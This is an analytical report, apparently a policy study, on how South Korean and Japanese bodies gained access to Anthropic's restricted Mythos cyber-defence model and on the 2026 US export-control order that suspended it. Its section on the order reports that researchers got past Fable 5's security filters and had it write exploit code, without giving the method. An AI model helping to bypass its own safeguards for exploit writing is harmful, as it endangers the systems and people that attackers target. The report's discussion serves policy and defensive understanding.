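The MOU was delayed because Anthropic's Seoul office opened late. Anthropic (2025) had announced in October that the office would open in early 2026, as its third in the Asia-Pacific region. Bae met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a summit in New Delhi in February and then pressed for an MOU, which the two sides planned to formalise once the company had appointed a head for South Korea. Anthropic eventually hired KiYoung Choi from the software company Snowflake and opened the office on 16 June, a day before the ministry announced the MOU. Seoul became the company's fourth office in the region, after those in Japan, India and Australia.

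Japan's memorandum followed the same pattern. Amodei signed it the week Anthropic opened its Tokyo office, on a trip when he also met the prime minister. These are only two cases, but they suggest that the timing of such agreements depends at least partly on when Anthropic expands its business in a country. A government that relies on an MOU to join a security programme may therefore have to wait until Anthropic opens a local office and appoints someone to run it.

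The Korean MOU is broader than the Japanese one. The ministry and Anthropic agreed to study how AI affects attack and defence, to assess models' safety and potential for misuse in Korean, and to test autonomous AI agents by attacking them. The Korea AI Safety Institute will work with the company to evaluate models and agents. On cybersecurity, the two sides will look for vulnerabilities, including in the financial sector, and share expertise and information about threats. Neither side mentioned Glasswing or promised early access to new models when announcing the agreement. South Korea had already signed similar agreements with Nvidia, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

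### Why KISA and not the institute

The ministry did not explain why it had dropped the plan to join through the institute. It said it planned to work through KISA to help major Korean companies and institutions use AI-based security inspection, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government and Corporations Secure Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. Unlike the institute, KISA already had the contacts and staff for that.

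The Korea AI Safety Institute's job is to define and measure the risks of advanced AI. Its *AI Safety Assessment* lists four tasks: classifying risks, developing evaluation frameworks, carrying out evaluations, and building the datasets and tools for them. Its examples of serious risks are models that help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that escape human control. The institute works with companies on methods, but it has no stated duty to protect their networks. After a visit to its offices in Seongnam, near Seoul, 정 (2026) reported in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* that staff use their own evaluation platform to test Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities, including in cybersecurity.

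KISA's head, Lee Sang-jung, told a parliamentary audit in October that the agency watches for attacks around the clock, responds to incidents and gives victims technical help (방, 2026, *KISA 원장 "AI 대전환 맞아 새로운 보안 위협 직면"*). KISA also handles reports of leaked personal data and has separate divisions for responding to digital threats and preventing them. In the first half of 2026, KISA and the ministry staged mock break-ins at 42 companies' websites and found 147 flaws (김, 2026, *42개 기업 홈페이지서 147개 취약점 나왔다*). Companies were therefore used to hearing from KISA about security flaws in their systems.

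The law also connects KISA with operators. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists KISA and the science ministry among the country's cybersecurity regulators. Since 1 October, an amended Network Act has let the minister demand records from an online service provider, or open an investigation, when there are only signs of an attack. A review committee that includes KISA experts first decides whether an investigation is needed, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The change came too late to influence the choice in June, but it extended the kind of work KISA already did.

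A more telling decision came in late May, days before Anthropic's expansion, when the government placed a new vulnerability management centre in KISA, according to a column by the head of a Korean security firm (김, 2026, *빠른 해킹은 요란하고, 위험한 해킹은 조용하다*). The centre was part of a plan to manage information about flaws and patches in one place. If KISA was going to collect information about flaws and help companies repair them, it made sense to give KISA the model that finds them. It's also possible that officials put the centre there because they already knew KISA would be admitted.

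Anthropic may also have preferred KISA. Glasswing gives access for defensive work, and Anthropic looked for members whose systems or code many people depend on. The institute has no such systems. KISA doesn't run the country's networks either, but it deals every day with the companies that do. The MOU later divided the work similarly, with model evaluation for the institute and a separate part on cybersecurity. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that the institute failed some test.

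South Korea could have chosen KISA without excluding the institute. It could have asked for evaluation access for its institute, as Britain had, and defensive access for KISA. The institute's staff know how to measure a model's cyber skills, which would help KISA judge how far to trust the model's findings.

### What KISA may not scan

The PHP emergency in October exposed a large gap in KISA's authority. The government raised the national cyber alert level on 22 October and urged organisations to update. The next day Han Jun-ho, a Democratic Party lawmaker, asked Lee Sang-jung how many public bodies ran vulnerable versions of PHP and how many had installed the patch. Lee did not know, according to *KISA "PHP 취약 버전 사용 현황, 아직 파악 못 해"* (안, 2026). He believed most public administrative bodies did not use PHP, and said KISA was not in a position to scan their systems under Korean rules.

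Joining Glasswing could not solve this problem. South Korea has separate rules for attacks on state agencies, public institutions and schools, and access to a model, however good, would not give KISA permission to run it on a ministry's servers. The Korea AI Safety Institute would presumably have had no more authority to do so. The National Intelligence Service attended the May meeting, but in June the government announced KISA as the member. Han told KISA to work out with the government whatever it could not do alone, and Bae promised to report to parliament on measures across all ministries.

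### The companies

Reports also named Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom as members, but only SK Telecom confirmed it, and Samsung declined to comment. SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, announced on 4 June that it had early access to Mythos and was testing it under strict rules. According to Herald Business, the chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix were still showing that they met Anthropic's security requirements. They were expected to look for flaws that could expose data about chip design and manufacturing.

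All three companies had invested in Anthropic. Samsung and SK hynix joined its Series H funding round, reportedly investing more than a trillion won between them, according to The Korea Times' *Korea joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing for Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. SK Telecom had invested earlier. The press did not name NAVER, a large internet company whose entire engineering organisation uses Claude Code, among the members.

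Investment may have helped the chipmakers join, but they had a good claim to membership anyway because their products are in computers all over the world. SK Telecom had a weaker claim because it serves tens of millions of people, fewer than the 100 million that Anthropic used as a guide for most new members. KISA was not an investor, so investment cannot explain the government's entry.

### The interruption in June

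SK Telecom lost its access within days. The White House told Anthropic to cut the company off because its alleged ties to China alarmed US officials, and Anthropic complied at once, according to a WIRED report relayed in The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. SK Telecom denied the ties. Its parent, SK Group, has large business interests in China and held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009. A stake that ended 17 years ago is weak evidence of a security risk today, though US officials may have had other information.

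The Washington Post reports a further reason for the alarm. After the US government had approved the 111 organisations, Anthropic told officials that about 50 more had access, then took several days to name them. One of the 50 was a Korean telecom company. SK Telecom had apparently met Anthropic's conditions without Washington getting a chance to check it.

The export-control order of 12 June then affected the other Korean members. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the order blocked KISA, Samsung and SK Telecom. SK Telecom seems to have lost access earlier, as *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (Tom's Hardware) dates its removal to some days before the order. How much KISA lost is less clear, because the order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whereas KISA had expected to receive the older Mythos Preview and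 Claude Security.

The interruption stopped little work. The Korean companies were still at an early stage and had not begun to use the model actively, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. SK Telecom's "testing" on 4 June was therefore probably preparation. On 14 June a ministry official said only that the government was establishing the facts and discussing its response. Three days later the ministry signed its MOU with Anthropic, but Anthropic's newest models remained switched off after the signing.

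The US government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 about three weeks after imposing them, according to Design Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Export Restrictions Lifted… Global Service Resumes* (2026). This restored ordinary customers' access to a public model, but it did not necessarily give KISA access to the restricted one. ENISA had to wait until September to test Mythos 5.

### Work since the summer

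In *"AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼"*, 안 and 서 (2026) reported from the parliamentary audit that by October the ministry and KISA were using AI to look for flaws in critical infrastructure, commercial software and open-source code, but they did not name the model. It may have been Mythos, but Opus was available to any customer and OpenAI had set up a partnership with South Korea in June, so any results cannot simply be credited to Glasswing. The government had identified about 1,200 companies, in fields such as finance, healthcare and energy, where an attack would do the most damage, and attackers were still breaking into financial firms.

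The ministry had asked for funds to run KISA's vulnerability centre in 2027, but the government left them out of its budget plan when it set priorities. Lee Juhee, who in April had called for a dedicated body and a budget, raised the omission at the audit on 6 October, and Bae said he would try to secure the money with parliament's help. The institute's field was not well funded either. The ministry planned to spend 224 times as much on AI performance and infrastructure as on AI safety and trust in 2027, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026).

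Bae also wants a Korean AI model that specialises in security. The government had planned to have one by July 2027, and he said at the audit that the government would bring the date forward in stages.

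## Japan: access arranged between finance ministries

Japan got into Project Glasswing through its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, who is also responsible for the country's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency. She raised Claude Mythos with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, when he visited Tokyo in May 2026. He promised access within about two weeks, but it took three. On 2 June Katayama told reporters that Japan's government and some of its financial institutions were among the new members, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). The Japan AI Safety Institute had signed its memorandum of understanding with Anthropic seven months earlier, but Katayama credited the two finance ministries with securing access.

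### Bessent's promise

Katayama and Bessent had dinner for about two hours on 11 May and met for another 35 minutes the next morning. It was their fifth meeting in person. According to the Financial Services Agency transcript for 12 May, Katayama learned that the Treasury had made considerable progress over the previous two weeks on "protocols" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Japan's three largest banks, the megabanks MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank, lobbied Bessent themselves that day. The American side signalled that it would look favourably on their request, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The business daily Nikkei expected them to have the model by the end of May, as Bridge reported in *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month*. Bessent also told the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi,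 that he intended to provide access as quickly as possible, Katayama said in the Financial Services Agency transcript for 22 May.

Thirteen days before the Tokyo meeting, a White House official said the administration opposed expanding Glasswing. Either the White House had softened its position by 12 May, or the Treasury was confident it could persuade the rest of the government.

On 29 May the banks were still waiting for access. Katayama said that two weeks sometimes turns into four, and guessed that American officials were still dealing with Trump's executive order and with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to that day's Financial Services Agency transcript. OpenAI had no such dispute, and some Japanese banks already had access to its cyber model.

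The promise probably did not get Japan in earlier than other countries. South Korea's cyber agency joined in the same expansion, and its science ministry had dealt with Anthropic directly. The finance route probably had more influence on which organisations got in. The press named a cyber agency, two chipmakers and a phone company as Korean members, whereas the only Japanese companies the government mentioned were financial institutions.

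### Why finance went first

Katayama gave two main reasons on 2 June. First, finance depends on cross-border transactions, and a particularly large number of instant payments pass between Japan and the United States, so a successful attack on a Japanese bank could quickly affect the United States. Second, finance is licensed in every country, so each government already has an authority responsible for protecting depositors and the credit system, and these authorities talk to each other regularly. After their talks in Tokyo in May, for example, Katayama and Bessent were due to meet again within a week at a G7 finance ministers' meeting in Paris.

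She later added that criminals mostly want money. Attacks for fraud or money laundering are far more common than attacks on national defence, so banks are the most likely targets.

*高度自律型 AI の脅威に対するサイバーセキュリティ対策の抜本的強化について*, a proposal on the website of former digital minister Masaaki Taira, also recommended starting with finance, because financial systems are closely connected and process transactions in real time. It proposed that the government then extend the arrangement to other infrastructure.

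These arguments explain why finance ministries could act quickly, but they are weaker evidence that banks needed the model most. A long power cut would also stop payments, and a water company has no counterpart in Washington with a reason to worry about it. Large banks also tend to have more security staff than hospitals or local utilities. Even within finance, the first members were the strongest institutions. When a reporter suggested in April that regional banks were especially vulnerable, Katayama replied that her agency supervised all banks and could not allow a loss of confidence anywhere.

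### The working group

Katayama had started preparing the banks before anyone in Japan had access. On 24 April she met the heads of the megabanks, the governor of the Bank of Japan, the head of the Tokyo Stock Exchange and an official from the National Cybersecurity Office, which coordinates the government's cyber defence. The banks said each could learn only so much about the threat alone. She proposed a working group and called it a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for finance, according to the Financial Services Agency transcript of the meeting's press conference.

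The agency explained in *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures”* (2026) that the group was meant to help banks, technology companies and public bodies agree on what the threat was and how to respond. Its name is a little misleading, since it had no model to give its members. Okasaka, in *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*, reported that the 36 members would discuss how to handle newly found flaws, defend against attacks and cope if the defences fail. Osamu Terai, Mizuho's chief information security officer, was to chair the first meeting on 14 May.

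| Members | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and an exchange operator | 6 | The three megabanks, Rakuten Bank, Japan Exchange Group |
| Technology companies | 12 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, NTT Data, Fujitsu, Hitachi |
| Industry bodies and linked institutions | 14 | Associations of regional banks, insurers and securities dealers |
| Public bodies, besides the Financial Services Agency as secretariat | 4 | Bank of Japan, finance ministry, National Cybersecurity Office, Japan AI Safety Institute |

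Technology companies outnumbered financial firms two to one. Katayama had said in April that the IT industry would have to take part because it distributes the patches.

The group meets in private, but it produced guidance quickly. On 22 May the agency published its *Request Regarding “Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions”* (2026), which gave banks about a month to prepare for a large number of newly discovered flaws. Banks had to identify their most important systems, starting with those that outsiders can reach, such as internet banking, and then install overdue patches, close unnecessary network connections and find more staff for repairs. The agency also told top executives to decide in advance when they would shut down a service to protect it.

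A bank could do all this without Mythos. The guidance even drew on Britain's access to evaluate the model, citing the UK AI Security Institute's caution about attacks on well-defended systems. The agency's English list of *Press Releases (2026)* shows nothing further from the group after June, though that may reflect the group's secrecy.

### Permission without a start date

Asked on 2 June whether Japan already had access, Katayama said she understood that it did, but that "when actual work begins is a separate matter", and she had no technical details about the timing. Banks also had to pass security checks and sign agreements with Anthropic before using the model on live systems, according to FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model*.

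Two weeks later they were still preparing. By then Anthropic had switched off its newest models because of the US export-control order. According to the Financial Services Agency transcript for 16 June, Katayama said the interruption was not necessarily a major problem, since Japan was still building its test environment. In the same answer, she maintained that Japan had started testing earlier than other countries. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless she counted the preparations as part of the testing.

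One difficulty was that Japanese banks still run many systems on their own computers rather than in a cloud provider's data centre. Mythos runs on outside servers, so a bank that wants to use it to examine code has to send that code off its premises, and perhaps abroad. On 24 June Katayama said that sending source code abroad had been a major concern for the financial sector. She welcomed Google's offer to provide the megabanks with CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws and writes patches, because Google has data centres in Japan and promised not to store customers' data. According to the Financial Services Agency transcript for that day, she noted that some other companies' terms allowed temporary storage.

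She also thought on-premises systems might lead Japanese banks to develop distinctive defences. That may happen, but for now each bank has to install its own patches, whereas a cloud provider can often repair a shared service for all its customers at once.

The government could ask Washington to give the banks access, but it could not set a starting date or a price, because it had paid nothing and was not getting involved in the contract terms. Katayama would not say which banks had access, or how many, because these were transactions between private companies. The megabanks can presumably afford Anthropic's fees, but a regional credit cooperative might not be able to, and Katayama offered no subsidy.

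### Who can repair a bank's software

The vendors that build and maintain the banks' systems are a bigger obstacle. Katayama said that only companies such as Microsoft or Apple could do all the testing themselves, and that few people believed the banks had written all their own code. When a reporter asked whether Japanese vendors also belonged to Glasswing, she answered only that the American side knew which vendors had built the systems. A bank might therefore be allowed to use Mythos while the engineers who understand the bank's software are not.

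Suppose a large bank wants to check its online transfer system. An IT company wrote the system 15 years ago, still holds the source code, and maintains the system under a contract that covers routine weekday updates. The bank has signed its agreement with Anthropic and can use the model.

The bank first needs the vendor's consent to show the code to an American company's model. If the vendor refuses, the licence may still allow the bank to have Mythos examine the finished program without its source code. But the bank would then have only a description of any flaw found, which it could not fix without the source code.

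Suppose the vendor agrees and the model reports 200 serious flaws. If the bank's results resemble those from Anthropic's early scan of open-source projects, about 180 will be real and about 125 will be as serious as the model rated them. The vendor's engineers have to confirm each flaw, change the code and check that transfers still work. At two working days per serious flaw, the 125 would take 250 days of work, or ten weeks for a team of five. If a second bank uses its own modified version of the product and needs the same five engineers, both banks may wait twice as long.

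Even then, the bank cannot install the patches during business hours, and the contract does not cover nights or holidays. In its May guidance, the Financial Services Agency told banks to check that their maintenance contracts covered urgent patches at night and on holidays, and that vendors had enough staff if many banks needed repairs at once. If either was lacking, banks were to decide in advance which repairs could wait.

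While it waits, the bank can put a filter, called a virtual patch, in front of the system to block attempts to exploit a known flaw. The filter does not stop attacks that reach the system by another route, and attackers may find a variation that it does not detect. The bank could also install patches sooner by testing them less thoroughly, but this risks breaking its own service.

More access to Mythos would not shorten the repair queue and might lengthen it, because the model would find more flaws for the same engineers to fix. The bank needs a better contract and more of the vendor's staff, and neither Bessent nor Anthropic can supply those.

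One advantage of relying on vendors is that a company repairing a megabank's system probably works for other banks too, and can use what it learned from the megabank to help them. Katayama was counting on this when a reporter asked in May how the knowledge would reach other financial institutions and infrastructure operators, though she mentioned only other major institutions as the vendors' customers. She was less confident about industries outside finance, where private companies did not have the same relationships of trust.

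### Electricity, water and telecommunications

Anthropic's June expansion included power, water and communications companies around the world, but it is not clear whether any were Japanese. Katayama said Japan had given the United States a list of sectors it considered necessary, and left the details to Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister for digital affairs and cybersecurity. Matsumoto welcomed the expansion the next day. But on 5 June the government had not disclosed whether any company outside finance had access, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Taira met Anthropic executives that week and urged the government to extend coverage to all critical infrastructure. No later official statement seems to have clarified whether any company outside finance has access.

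These sectors did receive advice. On 18 May the National Cybersecurity Office and several ministries sent infrastructure operators a joint warning, *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026), asking senior managers to prepare for faster attacks and for more flaws and patches. The warning was part of Project YATA-Shield, the office's plan for dealing with advanced AI. A summary by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, lists early work in finance and its later extension to other fields as one of the plan's measures.

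The office was involved in the talks on access. It had been in contact with the US government and Anthropic since April, according to a Japanese news report quoted by the aggregator PulseAugur in *Japan secures access to AI model Mythos for cyber defense*. After Japan was admitted, the office was to work with companies and their IT suppliers on repairs. It is therefore probably the main user of the government's own access, though Katayama did not say which body would be.

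In July the government made YATA-Shield one of its two cybersecurity priorities for the year and approved common standards for 16 infrastructure sectors, including electricity, water and telecommunications. Ministries will now have to name the operators in each sector, according to a September note by the lawyers Shimizu and Ishikawa. This should make it easier to decide which operators need a model, but the standards do not provide one.

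The Japan AI Safety Institute has had a supporting role. It sits on the banks' working group and is responsible for technical support under YATA-Shield, but neither role required it to negotiate the banks' entry. According to Computer Weekly, a draft government plan released on 19 June would expand the institute's role in evaluating advanced models. The July decisions included a promise to strengthen the institute considerably.

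Sectors outside finance had little time to prepare. By early November attackers had broken into dozens of companies and government agencies, and the government announced an emergency package (Associated Press, *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks*, 2026). On 27 November it launched a unit to advise companies on cyber threats (Nippon.com, *Japan Govt Launches Unit to Advise Firms on Cyber Threats*, 2026). Earlier access to Mythos might not have prevented these attacks, since many intrusions exploit stolen passwords or old flaws that already have patches.

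### Relying on one relationship

The finance route was fast for government. Katayama was promised access five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and got it three weeks later, while European Commission officials were still asking for the model in late May. The Treasury was also a sensible partner because it was already working with the AI companies, and Trump's order of 2 June put it in charge of the American clearinghouse for flaws.

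But Japan had a minister's word rather than a published agreement, and this mattered within two weeks, when Anthropic switched off its newest models. Katayama said Washington had not yet given Japan a precise official explanation, and asked for treatment at least as good as any other country's. On 24 June she expected the service to return soon because Bessent had told her it would. A different finance minister, or a Treasury secretary with less influence in the White House, might not have got even that assurance.

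The finance route also suited Katayama and Bessent, who could discuss banks with authority, but another minister had to take up the case for power stations. An arrangement between the two countries' cyber agencies might have served more sectors, though it could easily have taken longer. CISA, the obvious American partner, did not have full access itself until June. Starting with finance in May was therefore reasonable, but it would be a mistake to make the other sectors wait for access through the same channel.

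Katayama has since tried to broaden the arrangement. She told Jiji Press, in *Japan's Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026), that banks had to decide which systems to repair first and that the G7 countries would discuss common criteria. *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reports that by August Japanese banks were working with both Google and Anthropic on cyber defence. Having several suppliers protects the banks if one supplier withdraws its model or raises its price. It protects them less against a decision by the US government, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, and OpenAI too had coordinated its offer to the Japanese banks with that government.

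## The US export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, the US Commerce Department told the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, but Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations. Its foreign partners were still waiting for access, although Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give it to them.

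### From launch to withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with its security filters on, and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable 5's filters, and their report reached the government.

Amodei argued in several calls with senior officials that the gap was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company was given 90 minutes to pull the model and had no earlier warning of a security threat. The administration's version is that Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

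Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on the Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to supply the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times published as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

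After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A third letter, on 30 June, ended the requirement for both models.

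| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | All customers | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | All customers | Approved US organisations; Anthropic was still discussing others with the government |

### Why Americans lost access too

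The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic cut them off too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Checking passports would also have failed, because the rules on foreigners inside the country do not apply to permanent residents, according to *Deemed exports*, export-control guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. A French engineer in Seattle could therefore lawfully use Fable 5 with a green card but not with a work visa, and Anthropic had no reason to know which she had.

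Many people also use a model without logging in to Anthropic. A company may have built Fable 5 into a sales platform or coding tool, so that a foreign employee's request reaches Anthropic under the company's account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers about such hidden connections in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic would have needed every customer to sort its staff by immigration status.

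This explanation is convincing for Fable 5 but less so for Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew the few organisations that had Mythos 5 and could probably have checked them within days. Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown certainly gave American businesses a reason to complain. But the Mythos partners also employ foreigners, and Lutnick did not remove that difficulty until 26 June.

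### How the licence requirement works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through regulations. When it publishes a rule or adds an item to its control list, every exporter can see what needs a licence.

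BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately and binds only that company. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to certain buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

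Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which requires the secretary to control exports of certain emerging technologies and allows him to start by "informing a person that a license is required". But this power covers only technology that the government has already identified as essential to national security, in a process that involves several departments and public comment.

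The government seems not to have done this for Mythos or Fable. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said BIS needs formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments for a licence, but not for an "is informed" letter. That may be right about letters in general, but section 4817 requires the other departments to be involved earlier, when the government decides which technologies to control.

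The second ground is section 744.22 of the regulations. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This ground does not depend on the identification process, but it concerns a short list of countries, and the order also covered Canada and Japan, which are not on that list.

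The government could answer that a rule limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer needs only an account, which he could open in Singapore or borrow from someone in Seoul. Section 744.22 also covers diversion through other countries. Mayer Brown agrees that the models' reported skill at cyberattacks gave a factual basis for seeing a risk, but calls a licence requirement for every foreigner unprecedented.

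BIS reviews applications under section 744.22, the regulation chosen for the order, with a "presumption of denial". That makes sense for Russian military intelligence, but the presumption, read literally, applied equally to allies, such as a Dutch cyber agency asking for Mythos 5.

According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order covered transfers abroad as well as releases to foreigners inside the United States. The main definitions are in Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) and the sections that follow it:

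- Export: sending an item out of the United States.
- Re-export: sending it from one foreign country to another.
- In-country transfer: passing it to someone else within the same foreign country.
- Deemed export: releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.
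- Deemed re-export: releasing it abroad to a citizen of a third country, for example when a Dutch company shows American technology to an Indian employee.

### Whether using a model is an export

These definitions fit a transfer in which someone receives the technology. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the servers.

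BIS had long accepted that distinction. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Together with the opinions, the bill suggests that BIS did not already have the power to control such use, although Congress sometimes legislates only to confirm a power that an agency already has.

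*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, considers how the government might reply that access to a model gives away its technology little by little. A foreign laboratory can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make every conversation with Fable 5 one.

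Another theory avoids this problem. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If the model writes instructions for a cyberattack tool that the regulations already cover, the answer might be controlled technology, and the user plainly receives it. This argument is better, but it applies only to dangerous answers, not the whole model. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

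An exemption in American sanctions law, section 1702(b), may further limit the secretary's power. It covers "informational materials", among other things, and section 4817 does not let the secretary control anything it covers. The Harvard essay describes the exemption as a restriction on sanctions that the export regulations lack, but the text of section 4817 applies it to the first of Lutnick's two grounds.

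Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, made the argument about informational materials when it sued the government on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the court did not decide whether the order was lawful.

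### Three people under the order

Assume that the government was right and that using a model does count as an export. The order then affected three users as follows.

An analyst at Canada's cyber agency in Ottawa could not use Mythos 5 without a licence. She was outside the United States, and her employer was a foreign person, a term that includes foreign governments and their agencies, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports*. The permission of 26 June did not help her because the approved list was American. From 30 June she no longer needed a licence, but she needed Anthropic to give her agency access.

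Giving Mythos 5 to an Indian engineer on a work visa at a Seattle software company was a deemed export to India, even if he never left the city. With a green card, he would have needed no licence. After 26 June, his access depended mainly on his employer's status. He could use the model alongside his American colleagues if the company was on the approved list, but otherwise he had to wait.

The American who works for a Japanese bank is the hardest case. Anthropic's statement described a ban on foreign nationals, which would not include her, but Lutnick's wording was broader. If she worked in Tokyo, giving her the model meant sending it to a foreign destination, whatever her nationality. If she worked in New York, she was not a foreign person, but her employer probably was if it was incorporated only in Japan. An account in the bank's name arguably gave the model to the bank. In New York,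 she could safely have used the model if she worked for a subsidiary incorporated in the United States, or if she used her own account at home.

In practice, none of the three could use either model for the first two weeks, because Anthropic had switched them off for everyone.

### Was the order justified?

The government has not published the evidence behind the order. Anthropic understood that the concern was Amazon's report, in which researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, claimed that the method made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

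Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

The company also objected to the standard and the procedure. It argued that every model on the market has some narrow weakness of this kind, so recalling a model over one would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, since it had recently filed to go public and was valued at more than $900 billion. But Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models only days before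 the order, so the company did not invent its position to escape the order.

Officials did not have Anthropic's test results on 12 June. They knew that Fable 5 was Mythos 5 behind filters, that somebody had got past the filters, and that Anthropic considered such a model too dangerous to release without them. Nobody could rule out within a few hours that the method would unlock something worse, and Anthropic had conceded that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak one day. A successful attack on a hospital or power grid could do permanent harm, whereas Anthropic could restore a wrongly suspended product within weeks.

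The reported bypass is a good argument for a short pause but a poor one for singling out foreigners, because it is as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one in Romania. If Anthropic could have sorted its users by nationality, Americans would have kept using a model with a reported weakness while allied cyber agencies lost access. The argument is even weaker for Mythos 5, because its vetted users already had looser safeguards and little need to bypass them.

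For Mythos 5, officials may have worried more about who the partners were. Semafor reported American concern that one partner, apparently SK Telecom, was too closely linked to China. According to Fortune, an Anthropic spokesperson told another publication that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. That is hard to reconcile with reports that Anthropic removed SK Telecom at the White House's request. If those reports are right, Anthropic removed the suspect partner before the government restricted all the others.

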